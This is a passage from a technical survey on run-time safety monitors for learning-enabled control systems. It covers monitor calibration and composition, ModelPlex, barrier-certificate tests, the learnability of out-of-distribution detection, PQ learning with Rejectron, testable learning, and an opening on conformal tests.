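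Suppose a monitor outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The assumption holds in 70% of the cases where the output is 0.9 and 60% of the cases where it is 0.3. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, so the ECE is 0.25. The CCE is 0.2, because only the output of 0.9 is too high. If the CCE is zero or less, no output is too high. The CCE matters more for a gate, since an overstatement can cause a false acceptance but an understatement can only cause a false alarm.

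Raw monitors are often badly calibrated. The researchers correct each one with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples where they know whether the assumption held. They can also weight the fit to penalise overconfidence more heavily.

### The product rule and its error bound

If safety requires two independent assumptions to hold, the combined confidence is the product of the two monitor outputs. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. If either assumption alone is enough, the combined confidence is 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98.

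Assuming that redundant sensors fail independently is risky. If two cameras each work 90% of the time, that assumption gives a confidence of 0.99 that at least one is working, but if fog causes every failure and blinds both cameras at once, the true figure is 0.9.

Ruchkin and colleagues bound the error of the product for two assumptions that must both hold. The bound requires four conditions:

- The gap between each monitor's output and the true frequency is never more than e₁ for the first monitor and e₂ for the second.
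- Among all moments with the same combined confidence, the two assumptions hold independently of each other.
- Once a monitor's own output is known, the combined confidence gives no further information about its assumption.
- Knowing the combined confidence does not increase the variance of either monitor's output.

The ECE of the product is then at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

√(Var M₁ × Var M₂) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂.

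If both errors are 0.05 and both outputs have a variance of 0.04, the bound is 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0025, or about 0.14.

A second result limits how much the combined confidence can overstate the probability that both assumptions hold, and it does not need the variance condition. When the combined confidence is x, that probability is at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂), provided x exceeds both errors. With the same errors, a combined confidence of 0.9 guarantees only 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. This bound is pessimistic because it allows for both monitors to output 0.9, which would give a combined confidence of only 0.81. At a combined confidence of 0.5, the guarantee falls to about 0.20, and the researchers warn against assuming that low outputs are conservative.

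These bounds concern the assumptions, but an operator wants to know whether the system is safe. The system is provably safe whenever the assumptions hold, so it is at least as likely to be safe as the assumptions are to hold. Using the monitor's output to predict safety therefore does not increase the CCE. It can increase the ECE, because the system may stay safe after an assumption fails. The bound on the ECE grows by two terms: the chance of staying safe when the behaviour lies outside the model, and the chance of staying safe when the behaviour fits the model but violates the assumptions.

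The independence conditions are hard to check in a real system. Ruchkin and colleagues report that in their two case studies, the assumptions were approximately independent and the variance condition always held.

### The mountain car and the underwater vehicle

The first case study is a simulated car that has to reach the top of a hill within 110 steps. Its engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so it must first drive up the opposite slope to gain speed. One assumption is that the starting position and the sensor noise lie in the region the verifier covered. The monitor for this assumption simulates many combinations of the two, weights each by how well it fits the observations, and outputs the share of weight inside the region. The other assumption is that the car moves as the model predicts for the gentler of two possible hills, and its monitor tests this on the last six observations.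 The researchers ran the car 2,002 times.

The second is an underwater vehicle, run in a detailed simulator, that must stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline for the next 30 seconds. Here the first assumption concerns the vehicle's current position and heading, and the second assumption concerns its motion and sensors. Each of the 194 runs had a 33% chance of a jammed fin, which violates the second assumption.

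The table shows how well the monitors predicted safety. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, is an alternative to the product, but it needs examples in which both monitors ran together.

| Monitor | Car: AUC | Car: ECE | Car: CCE | Underwater: AUC | Underwater: ECE | Underwater: CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assumption only | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Second assumption only | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
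| Product | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Combining the monitors helps, but the product still overstates safety by up to 18 percentage points in both studies. None of the AUCs is high enough to guarantee any limit on the FPR95. Violated assumptions were a good sign of danger, since the car then stayed safe in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle in 6%.

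The researchers then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, the product's CCE fell to −0.08, so it no longer overstated safety, though its ECE rose from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, the CCE hardly changed. The second monitor became more conservative on average but less conservative when its output was above 0.9, the range in which a gate would accept. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than the final decision.

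### ModelPlex: deriving the monitor from the proof

Confidence composition treats each monitor as a black box and measures its errors on data. ModelPlex instead derives the monitor from the verified model and proves that the monitor is correct. Such a monitor is the strongest form of certified gate for a control system.

In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) explain the method with a water tank. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. At least once every ε seconds, a controller chooses a net inflow f, in litres per second, which must lie between −1 and (m − x)/ε. They prove that under this rule the level always stays between 0 and m.

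The obvious run-time check is whether the level is between 0 and m. But by the time that check fails, the tank has already overflowed. ModelPlex checks whether the model could have produced the step from the last measured state to the current one. Write x for the previous level, x⁺ for the new one, f⁺ for the chosen flow and t⁺ for the time since the controller last ran. The conditions are:

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
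- x⁺ = x + f⁺ × t⁺
- x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Let m be 10, x be 9.6 and ε be 2, so the largest permitted inflow is 0.2. If the controller chooses 0.5, the level could reach 10.6 before the controller runs again. The first condition fails, and a fallback replaces the command before any valve moves. If the controller chooses 0.2 but the level after two seconds is 9.7 instead of 10, the second condition fails. The tank may have a leak, and the proof no longer applies to it. A practical monitor allows some deviation here, because real water never follows the equation exactly.

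Engineers could write these conditions by hand, but it is easy to make mistakes. For example, the correct condition on the clock is 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, but an engineer might write t⁺ = 0 because the model resets the clock to zero before the water flows. ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to turn the model into arithmetic. Each step of the derivation may make the formula stricter than the model but never looser, so the resulting gate accepts only transitions that the model allows, though it may raise false alarms.

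ModelPlex produces three monitors. The controller monitor checks each command before the system carries it out. The model monitor checks the measured result afterwards, so it can detect a physical deviation only after the deviation has begun. The prediction monitor compensates for this delay by checking whether any deviation up to a stated limit could make the next state unsafe. If so, it triggers the fallback early.

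### What ModelPlex needs

The verified model must first resemble the real system. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that taking a proof about a bouncing ball and renaming the ball "car" does not make any actual car safer. ModelPlex would detect the mismatch, but it would do so by rejecting almost everything the car does.

The system must also measure the quantities in the model often enough. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends the method to noisy sensors and to actuators that do not follow the controller's commands exactly, as when a wheel slips. The monitor cannot measure the slip, so it infers from other measurements whether the slip stays within the modelled limit.

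The third requirement is a limit on how far reality can deviate from the model. Without this limit, we cannot conclude anything about what happens between measurements or after the latest one. Finally, the system needs a fallback action that is provably safe from the current state.

For systems that rely on cameras, the second requirement is the hardest to meet. If a neural network estimates the water level from an image, the formula checks that estimate, and the proof depends on the error staying within a limit that somebody has to justify separately.

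Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied ModelPlex to a neural network that drives a car on a motorway. They proved that a car in a single lane, with other cars ahead or behind, never collides on a trip of any length if its controller obeys certain limits. The formula ModelPlex derives can serve as a monitor that replaces unsafe actions with a fallback, or as a shield that picks the safe action to which the network assigns the highest probability.

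The work also showed, before any car was on the road, that the simulator supplied for training did not match the written specification that the model followed. The researchers tried to fix the inconsistencies but still found many unsafe behaviours in two networks trained in the simulator.

A third use is to prove in advance that the network's actions always satisfy the formula, as *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) does. A successful proof makes the controller monitor unnecessary, but the model monitor is still needed because no proof about the network can show that the brakes work as modelled.

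### Weakest assumptions about a perception network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, do not model the camera. They separate the camera and its neural network, which they cannot analyse, from the rest of the system. An algorithm then analyses the controller and the vehicle's motion to find which sequences of network outputs keep the vehicle safe. This gives the weakest assumption, which permits every sequence that guarantees safety and forbids all others.

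Their example is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses each image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers divide each quantity into three ranges, which gives nine possible outputs.

The algorithm lists all the states the controller and aircraft can reach, marks the unsafe ones, and works backwards to find the outputs that make an unsafe state unavoidable. It then removes the aircraft's true position from the description, because nothing on board measures it. This leaves a small table of permitted outputs.

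Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and the network's output makes it turn right. In the model, it is then in the right-hand third of the taxiway and still heading right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right again would exceed the heading limit. The monitor therefore permits only outputs that lead to a left turn, and stops the system if the network produces any other output.

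The monitor doesn't use the image, so fog or an adversarial perturbation cannot affect it directly. It checks whether the command resulting from the network's estimate is safe, not whether the estimate is right. It can do this without the image in this example because the starting position is known and each command has exactly one effect in the model, so the sequence of commands determines where the aircraft is. With a gust of wind or a slippery surface, the commands would no longer determine the aircraft's position, and the monitor could not detect the change.

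The monitors are small. With three ranges for the distance, the controller and aircraft together have 99 states and the monitor has 7. With 101 ranges, the controller and aircraft have 92,709 states and the monitor has 301, and the computation takes 82 seconds.

The monitor's drawback is that it interrupts trips. The researchers used 11,108 images to measure how often TaxiNet picks the wrong range, then calculated the probability that the monitor stops the aircraft. This probability approaches 1 as the trip gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. For instance, if the monitor had a 1% chance of stopping the aircraft at each step, it would stop 63% of trips within 100 steps.

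### Collecting evidence against a barrier certificate

Engineers cannot derive a monitor from unknown dynamics, but they may still have a barrier certificate, a function B that scores how dangerous each state is. B must never be negative, must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must not rise on average from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, a system that starts in state x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀).

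Neural networks can learn such functions from data, but a learned function may violate the third condition at some states, or stop satisfying it when the environment changes. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* addresses this by verifying the certificate over the states the system can soon reach. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical test that needs no model of the dynamics.

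The test keeps a running evidence value, which starts at 1. At each step it multiplies this value by 1 + λ × (change in B), where the stake λ is chosen using only earlier steps. With λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 multiplies the evidence by 1.1, and a fall to 0.08 multiplies it by 0.9. If the certificate is valid, B does not rise on average, so the evidence doesn't either. The probability that the evidence ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, by Ville's inequality.

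With α at 5%, the alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 20. If the certificate is valid, this happens in at most 5% of runs, however long they last. The limit is "anytime-valid", which means it holds even though the operator checks the evidence after every step and may stop at any moment. The evidence resets at the start of each run, so a fleet that makes 100 runs could have about five false alarms.

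### Results on valid and invalid certificates

Cao and colleagues first simulated two systems with valid certificates, using 1,000 starting states and 1,000 runs from each. At α = 5%, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% on one system and zero on the other.

They then invalidated the second certificate by adding a random push from step 100 onwards. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states, and for 79% on a third system, whose learned certificate was invalid from the beginning.

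An alarm does not mean the system is about to become unsafe. In a version of the test with a higher threshold early in the run, 47% of runs on the disturbed system raised an alarm, but none left the safe region. On the third system, 43% of runs left the safe region without intervention. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%, so for about half of the runs that would have left, the alarm came too late or not at all.

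The researchers also tested a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns images and instructions into movements. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant force on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without the alarm, and in 19 when the alarm could stop it. The alarm did not go off in any of the 30 fault-free runs. These results used a lower threshold early in the run, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, the arm left the workspace in 40 of the faulty runs.

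### Why the alarm comes late

The test chooses λ from recent changes in B, and sets it to zero unless those changes have been upward on balance. The first rise therefore adds no evidence. On the third system, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms in 100-step runs. In some of the robot runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated.

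A faster way of choosing λ would not fully solve this. λ can be at most 1/B, to keep the evidence from becoming negative. When B rises, the evidence can therefore grow by at most the same factor. If B climbs steadily from 0.1 to 1, the evidence reaches at most 10, and the system enters an unsafe state without triggering the alarm at 20.

Even when the certificate is valid, a starting value of 0.1 allows a 10% chance that the system leaves the safe region. A monitor that raised an alarm on every such exit could therefore have a false-alarm rate of 10%, twice the permitted 5%.

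## What can be learned about membership from samples

A monitor can check a written condition when the domain is defined by a barrier certificate or a range of angles, but a training distribution has no such condition, nor does an operational design domain (ODD) that exists only in the collected data. For these domains, the monitor has to learn the boundary from examples inside it, yet it must also reject kinds of outside input that nobody has collected.

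Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked when any algorithm can do this. In their problem, an algorithm receives n samples from an inside distribution and none from outside, and returns a rule h. In the simplest case, h only accepts or rejects inputs. In the full version, it also sorts inside inputs into classes. In operation, an unknown share α of the inputs comes from an unknown outside distribution.

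Write R_in(h) for the rule's false-alarm rate and R_out(h) for its false-acceptance rate. The overall error rate, called the risk, is

R_α(h) = (1 − α) × R_in(h) + α × R_out(h).

The algorithm picks h from a class H, such as all the rules that a network of a given size can compute. Detection is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk in H as n grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration. The gate may still make errors, as long as it ends up about as good as the best rule in H.

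### Why overlap prevents learning

Fang and colleagues found a condition that must hold whenever detection is learnable. For every α,

min R_α(h) = (1 − α) × min R_in(h) + α × min R_out(h),

where each minimum is the lowest value that rules in H can reach or approach. On the right-hand side, one rule may minimise false alarms and a different rule may minimise false acceptances. On the left, a single rule has to do both.

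Suppose each input is one number, with inside inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2 and outside inputs spread evenly between 1 and 3. A rule that accepts everything has no false alarms, and a rule that rejects everything has no false acceptances. Both minima on the right are zero, so the condition holds only if some rule makes no errors. But half of the inside inputs and half of the outside inputs lie between 1 and 2. If α is 0.5, every rule has a risk of at least 0.25, so the condition fails.

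The algorithm only has to match the best rule available, so unavoidable errors alone would not make detection unlearnable. But the best rule depends on α. If α is 0.1, the best rule accepts the overlap and has a risk of 0.05. If α is 0.9, the best rule rejects the overlap and also has a risk of 0.05, while accepting it would give a risk of 0.45. The training samples look the same in both cases, so more samples would not help the algorithm choose between the two rules.

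The general theorem is that if every pair of distributions is possible, detection is unlearnable unless all the rules in H accept exactly the same inputs. For fully connected neural networks with a single inside class, one overlapping pair among the possible pairs is enough to make detection unlearnable.

Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUC, which does not depend on α or on a threshold. The obstacle here is that the outside distribution is unknown. Outside inputs might overlap the low end of the inside range or the high end, and each case requires a different ranking of the same inside inputs.

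### Disjoint distributions can be unlearnable too

A second theorem covers distributions that do not overlap. It shows that OOD detection is unlearnable if H has a finite VC dimension, can reject any given input and contains rules that accept infinitely many inputs. The VC dimension of H is the largest number of inputs that rules in H can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension, which neural networks usually have, is enough for learnability in ordinary supervised learning but not in OOD detection.

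Suppose the inside inputs are a million scattered numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the outside input is always one other number, x. The perfect rule is to accept everything except x. After 1,000 samples, the algorithm has received at most 0.1% of the inside numbers. If it accepts numbers it has not received, it also accepts x. If it rejects them, it rejects at least 99.9% of future inside inputs.

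Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that a richer class of rules does not help, since even an algorithm that may return any rule cannot guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α) for every disjoint pair. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are outside. They also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever H contains a perfect rule and has a finite VC dimension. Their counterexample is the class of rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, which has a VC dimension of 1.

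### Assumptions that make detection learnable

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. With uniform learnability, a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution under consideration. With non-uniform learnability, the algorithm always stops after finitely many samples, but the number depends on the distribution and has no upper limit. The weaker requirement makes several more cases learnable:

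| Assumption about the inside and outside distributions | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the inside set has a known maximum diameter |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, if the inside set has a known maximum diameter |
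| They do not overlap, and the inside set is convex (in two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| As in the previous row, and the inside distribution has a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum diameter |

The algorithm for the second row accepts an input if it is within τ of a training example. No outside input can be that close to an inside one, so the gate is sound from the first sample, and further samples only reduce its false alarms.

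This gate is difficult to use for two reasons. First, it can require a very large number of samples. If the inside inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes almost four billion balls of radius τ, and even a tiny image has far more than ten dimensions. Second, somebody has to know τ, which depends on outside inputs that nobody has seen. The landing cone has no gap at all between inside and outside inputs, since an approach at 3.80 degrees is inside and one at 3.81 degrees is outside.

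If the inside set is convex, it contains every point between any two training examples, so a gate can accept the examples' convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them all. This gate is stricter than the earlier monitors, which accept boxes of neuron values. In the two-neuron example, the image taken in low sun (a = 0.6, b = 0.5) lies in the box but outside the hull of the four training images.

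The hull can still be a poor gate. Suppose 99% of inside inputs lie on the edge of a disc and 1% in its interior. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at the sampled points, so the gate rejects at least 99% of new inside inputs. The last row of the table excludes such cases by requiring a density, so no positive share of the inputs can lie exactly on the edge.

Fang and colleagues also prove that, for network-based rules and disjoint distributions, detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10²⁴¹ possible greyscale images of 10 by 10 pixels, and the theorem does not state how many samples are needed. Detection is also learnable if a class of limited complexity contains a perfect rule and the combined density of inside and outside inputs stays between fixed limits. These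 limits prevent outside inputs from concentrating at a single point, as they did at x. An attacker can violate this assumption by submitting the same image repeatedly.

Whether detection is feasible when outside inputs resemble inside ones remains, in their words, an "open question".

### Classifiers answer a different question

Most practical detectors reuse a network already trained to tell the inside classes apart, rather than learning the inside distribution from scratch. They compute a score from the network's confidence or from its features, the values in its last hidden layer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither score measures membership. Confidence measures how strongly the network favours one inside class over the others, and a feature score measures how far an input's features are from those of the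 training inputs. Training a network to tell cats from dogs does not require it to represent what distinguishes both from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat.

In one experiment, a small network learned to classify photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. It was then tested on photographs of dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, and a standard feature score, the Mahalanobis distance, separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUC of only 0.54.

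Li and colleagues tested whether better scores could solve the problem by giving a detector information that no real gate has. They fitted a linear classifier to features of both inside and outside images, using networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes. Even this detector made many errors on difficult outside images. With the largest network, pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUC was still below 0.95. Li and colleagues call the gap between this and a perfect AUC of 1 irreducible, which is slightly too strong, because a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features.

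A second comparison shows how much worse a gate performs when the outside distribution is unknown. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated inside images from a particular outside set raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked for one outside set made detection worse on others. This is the same obstacle as in the AUC theorems, where each outside distribution needs its own ranking.

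A network's confidence is an unreliable test of membership because it can be low for inputs inside the domain and high for inputs outside it. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so low confidence in any one label is appropriate even though the photographs are inside the domain. Confidence scores separated these photographs from outside images with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks also assigned as much confidence to pictures of striped textures, which are outside the domain, as to ordinary inside images. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of the confidence scores was above 60%.

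Li and colleagues also consider the usual remedies:

- **Modelling the network's uncertainty about its own weights.** This uncertainty shrinks as the inside data grow. With unlimited inside data it would vanish for every input, including outside ones.
- **Adding a class for "none of these".** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outside class. It recognised bottles and cans as outside, but not hamsters and mice.
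- **Training the network to be unsure about outside examples.** This improved detection on most of their tests with new classes. But it reduced accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered images of the known classes, which the network should have handled.

Estimating the density of inside inputs does not fix the problem either. Suppose inside inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and outside inputs follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A gate that uses the exact inside density and accepts inputs where it is high has an AUC of 0.86. It gives −2 and 2 the same score, although an input of −2 is about 400 times as likely under the inside distribution as under the outside one. A model that wrongly puts the inside mean far to the left ranks lower numbers as more inside-like, and has a higher AUC of 0.92 even though it fits the inside data worse. This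 can happen because judging membership depends on the ratio of the two densities, and inside data can be used to estimate only one of them.

This criticism does not apply when engineers define the certified domain by a density threshold, as in VeriFlow, because the density then determines membership by definition.

Both papers on learnability are more favourable to existing detectors. Fang and colleagues regard their theorems as support for confidence scores, because such scores can make detection learnable when the set of possible inputs is finite. But the theorems show only that some algorithm can find a network with a suitable score, not that the practice Li and colleagues criticise, training a network to classify, will find one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work because benchmark data are well separated. That would explain good benchmark results, but it would not justify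 trusting a gate when inputs outside the domain are less distinct from those inside it.

### Accepting inputs whose answer is settled

Another approach is to check whether the training data determine an input's correct output, rather than where the input came from. This targets the model scope, as Guérin and colleagues recommended.

Suppose a classifier decides from a runway's length whether it is long enough for a certain aircraft. The true answer changes from no to yes at some unknown length. In the training data, the longest runway that is too short measures 1,400 metres, and the shortest adequate one measures 1,600. Every threshold that fits these data lies between those two lengths, so a 5,000-metre runway is long enough under any of them, even if no training runway came close to that length. A gate can safely accept that runway although it is out-of-distribution. The choice of threshold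 affects the answer only between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, so a gate that rejects runways in this range accepts none that the classifier gets wrong.

The agreement region is the set of inputs on which all the classifiers in a chosen class that fit the training data give the same answer. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*, prove that a gate accepting exactly this region is the best possible among gates that guarantee a correct answer for every input they accept. No gate with that guarantee can accept an input outside the region, because some classifier that fits the data would contradict the answer.

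They extend the idea to adversarial perturbations with a reliability radius, the distance an attacker can move an input without making the answer wrong. At a measured length of 1,700 metres, the radius is 100 metres. If an attacker has altered the measurement by less than that, the actual runway is still long enough. The set of inputs with at least a given radius is the robustly reliable region. Unlike an ordinary robustness certificate, the radius guarantees that the answer is correct as well as stable, provided the true rule belongs to the chosen class.

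The gate needs no test data and can decide on one input at a time. But if it must make no errors, learning even rectangles can take exponentially many examples, according to an older result that Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) describe in *Beyond Perturbations*. They therefore allow a few errors.

### PQ learning and Rejectron

In PQ learning, P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q is the distribution of the test inputs, which may be entirely different. The algorithm receives labelled inputs from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier h and a set S of inputs to accept. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must achieve

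Pr_P(x is not in S) + Pr_Q(x is in S and h(x) is wrong) ≤ ε.

The first term is the rejection rate on inputs from the training distribution P, and the second is the fraction of inputs from the test distribution Q that the gate accepts and the system gets wrong. The definition sets no fixed limit on how many test inputs the gate rejects, since it may have to reject most of them if they are unfamiliar. The rejection rate on Q is at most the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

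The algorithm that Goldwasser and colleagues propose, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h that makes no errors on the training inputs.
2. Search for a rival classifier in the same class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees with it on as many of the accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they differ and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

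In the runway example, suppose h sets the threshold at 1,500 metres and ε is 5%. Of 100 test runways, 30 measure between 1,500 and 1,600 metres and 3 between 1,400 and 1,500. A rival with its threshold at 1,600 metres disagrees with h on 30 runways, so Rejectron rejects that range. The best remaining rival, with its threshold just above 1,400, disagrees on only 3, which is less than 5%, so the algorithm stops. It accepts those three runways and may be wrong about them, but it rejects 30 runways instead of 33.

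The proof relies on the true rule being one of the possible rivals. If h accepted and misclassified more than 5% of the test inputs, the true rule would disagree with h on those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training input, so with enough training data it seldom raises a false alarm by rejecting a new input from P.

With n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and a class of VC dimension d, Rejectron limits rejections on P to ε* and errors on Q to 2ε*, where

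ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

For thresholds on a line, d is 1. With 100,000 inputs of each kind and δ at 1%, the guarantee is at most 3.2% rejections and 6.4% errors. For a class with d = 1,000, reducing ε* to 1% takes about 1.8 billion inputs of each kind. For some classes, no algorithm could do much better, since Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the error shrinks no faster than √(d/n).

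A related guarantee covers an attacker who knows everything about h and can replace any test inputs with arbitrary ones. Rejectron withstands this because it chooses S after receiving the test inputs. If a gate is fixed in advance, an attacker who finds one accepted error can submit it repeatedly.

The researchers demonstrated this with handwritten letters. Half of one test set was ordinary, and the other half was thousands of nearly identical copies of a few letters that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when unsure, had an error rate of 77% on this set, but below 1% on a set in which half the letters were unfamiliar capitals. A simplified relative of Rejectron trains a model to tell training images from test images and rejects those that clearly belong to the test set. On both sets, it made few errors and rejected few letters that resembled the training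 data. The formal guarantee does not cover this version because it omits the repeated search for rivals.

Besides test data, PQ learning needs the correct answer for a given input to be the same in training and operation. If the test runways are wet, the true threshold moves and the guarantee no longer holds. Noisy labels also weaken the guarantee. If even the best classifier in the class is wrong on 1% of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that rejections and errors both stay below 3.5%. Each round of Rejectron requires finding the classifier with the fewest errors on a specially constructed dataset, which can be computationally hard.

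### Deciding when to stop during a sequence of actions

A vehicle makes many decisions in a row, and one wrong action changes the situations it meets next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to this case. Its algorithm, SeqRejectron, learns from recordings of an expert's trips and actions in the training environment. It also needs recordings of the same expert's trips in the new environment, but these can omit the actions. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but not the steering commands.

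SeqRejectron compares a base policy, a rule that chooses an action in each situation, with a set of validators. These are other policies that also match every recorded action in the training environment. The vehicle follows the base policy as long as every validator chooses the same action, and stops the first time one doesn't. With a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, 140 validators are enough, however long the trip. If Rejectron were run separately at each step, the number of recorded trips needed would grow with the square of the trip length.

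The algorithm guarantees that the vehicle rarely stops in the training environment and that, until it stops in the new one, its actions incur little more loss than the expert's would. For a class of a million deterministic policies, limiting stops to 5% takes about 78,000 recorded trips. With the same number of trips from the new environment, the bound on the extra loss is about a quarter of the maximum possible loss for a trip. These are worst-case figures, but they fall far short of what a safety case would need.

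Policies that choose actions at random require more data, and nobody has yet found an efficient way to run the algorithm for them. For such policies, Goel and colleagues also bound how much worse the whole trip can go when the expert takes over after the stop. For a gate that returns control to a human, this bound limits the risk of handing over in a situation from which the human cannot recover.

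### Testable learning accepts or rejects a whole test set

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, reduce the computation by asking for less. Their algorithm also receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs, but it makes one decision about the entire test distribution. It either rejects the distribution or accepts it and returns a classifier. It must meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

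- **Soundness:** if the algorithm accepts, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of inputs from the test distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, the algorithm accepts.

One method counts how many test inputs fall where the plausible classifiers disagree. In the runway example, 33 of the 100 test runways lie in the uncertain zone, so this method would reject all 100, including the 67 whose answers are certain.

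Another method compares moments, which are averages of the inputs and of products of the inputs. The algorithm rejects if any moment up to a chosen degree differs noticeably between the training distribution and the test data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the moments match and this average is small on the training data, it is also small on the test data. With 100 input variables, the algorithm must compare about 4.6 million moments up to degree four.

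These methods are efficient for some simple classes when the training inputs follow a known distribution, such as a normal distribution. For other classes, such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that testable learning takes time exponential in the number of input variables, while ordinary learning can be much faster.

Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to neural networks that output numbers. They assume nothing about the test inputs, but they require the training inputs to be bounded or to have few extreme values. They also require a limit on the size of the correct outputs, and they prove that some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

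For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which map any input into a fixed range, the running time is polynomial when the training inputs are bounded. For deeper networks with general activation functions, the time can grow exponentially, with an exponent of roughly k√k × 2^(t−1) / ε, where k is the number of units in the first hidden layer, t is the depth and ε is the error tolerance. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units, like the one Corsi and colleagues verified, has a depth of three. At an error tolerance of 0.1, its exponent is about 7,000, which makes the method unusable.

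The error guarantee also includes a term λ, the lowest combined error that any single network in the class can achieve on the training and test distributions. If wet runways change the correct answers, λ is large and the guarantee is weak, but the algorithm may still accept. It cannot detect the change because it has no test labels. Klivans and colleagues prove that the error guarantee of any algorithm in this setting must depend on λ.

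A run-time gate based on testable learning may also reject a harmless shift, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when nothing has changed. It can pass one dangerous image among 10,000 ordinary ones, because soundness limits only the average error. The theory also assumes that test inputs are independent samples, which successive camera frames are not. Even if they were, a camera taking ten images a second would need almost 17 minutes to collect 10,000, and the aircraft would have landed by then.

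## Conformal tests and what their guarantee covers

A conformal test decides on one input at a time and needs only examples from inside the domain. It works with any score, including the classifier-based scores that Li and colleagues criticise. It limits the false-alarm rate whatever the distribution of inputs inside the domain, but it does not limit the false-acceptance rate.

Conformal tests come from conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) proves that the guarantee holds even for a bad model and a small sample, though a bad model produces uselessly large sets. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) studies the version that a gate needs,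 which tests whether a new input comes from the same distribution as a reference set.

### The conformal p-value

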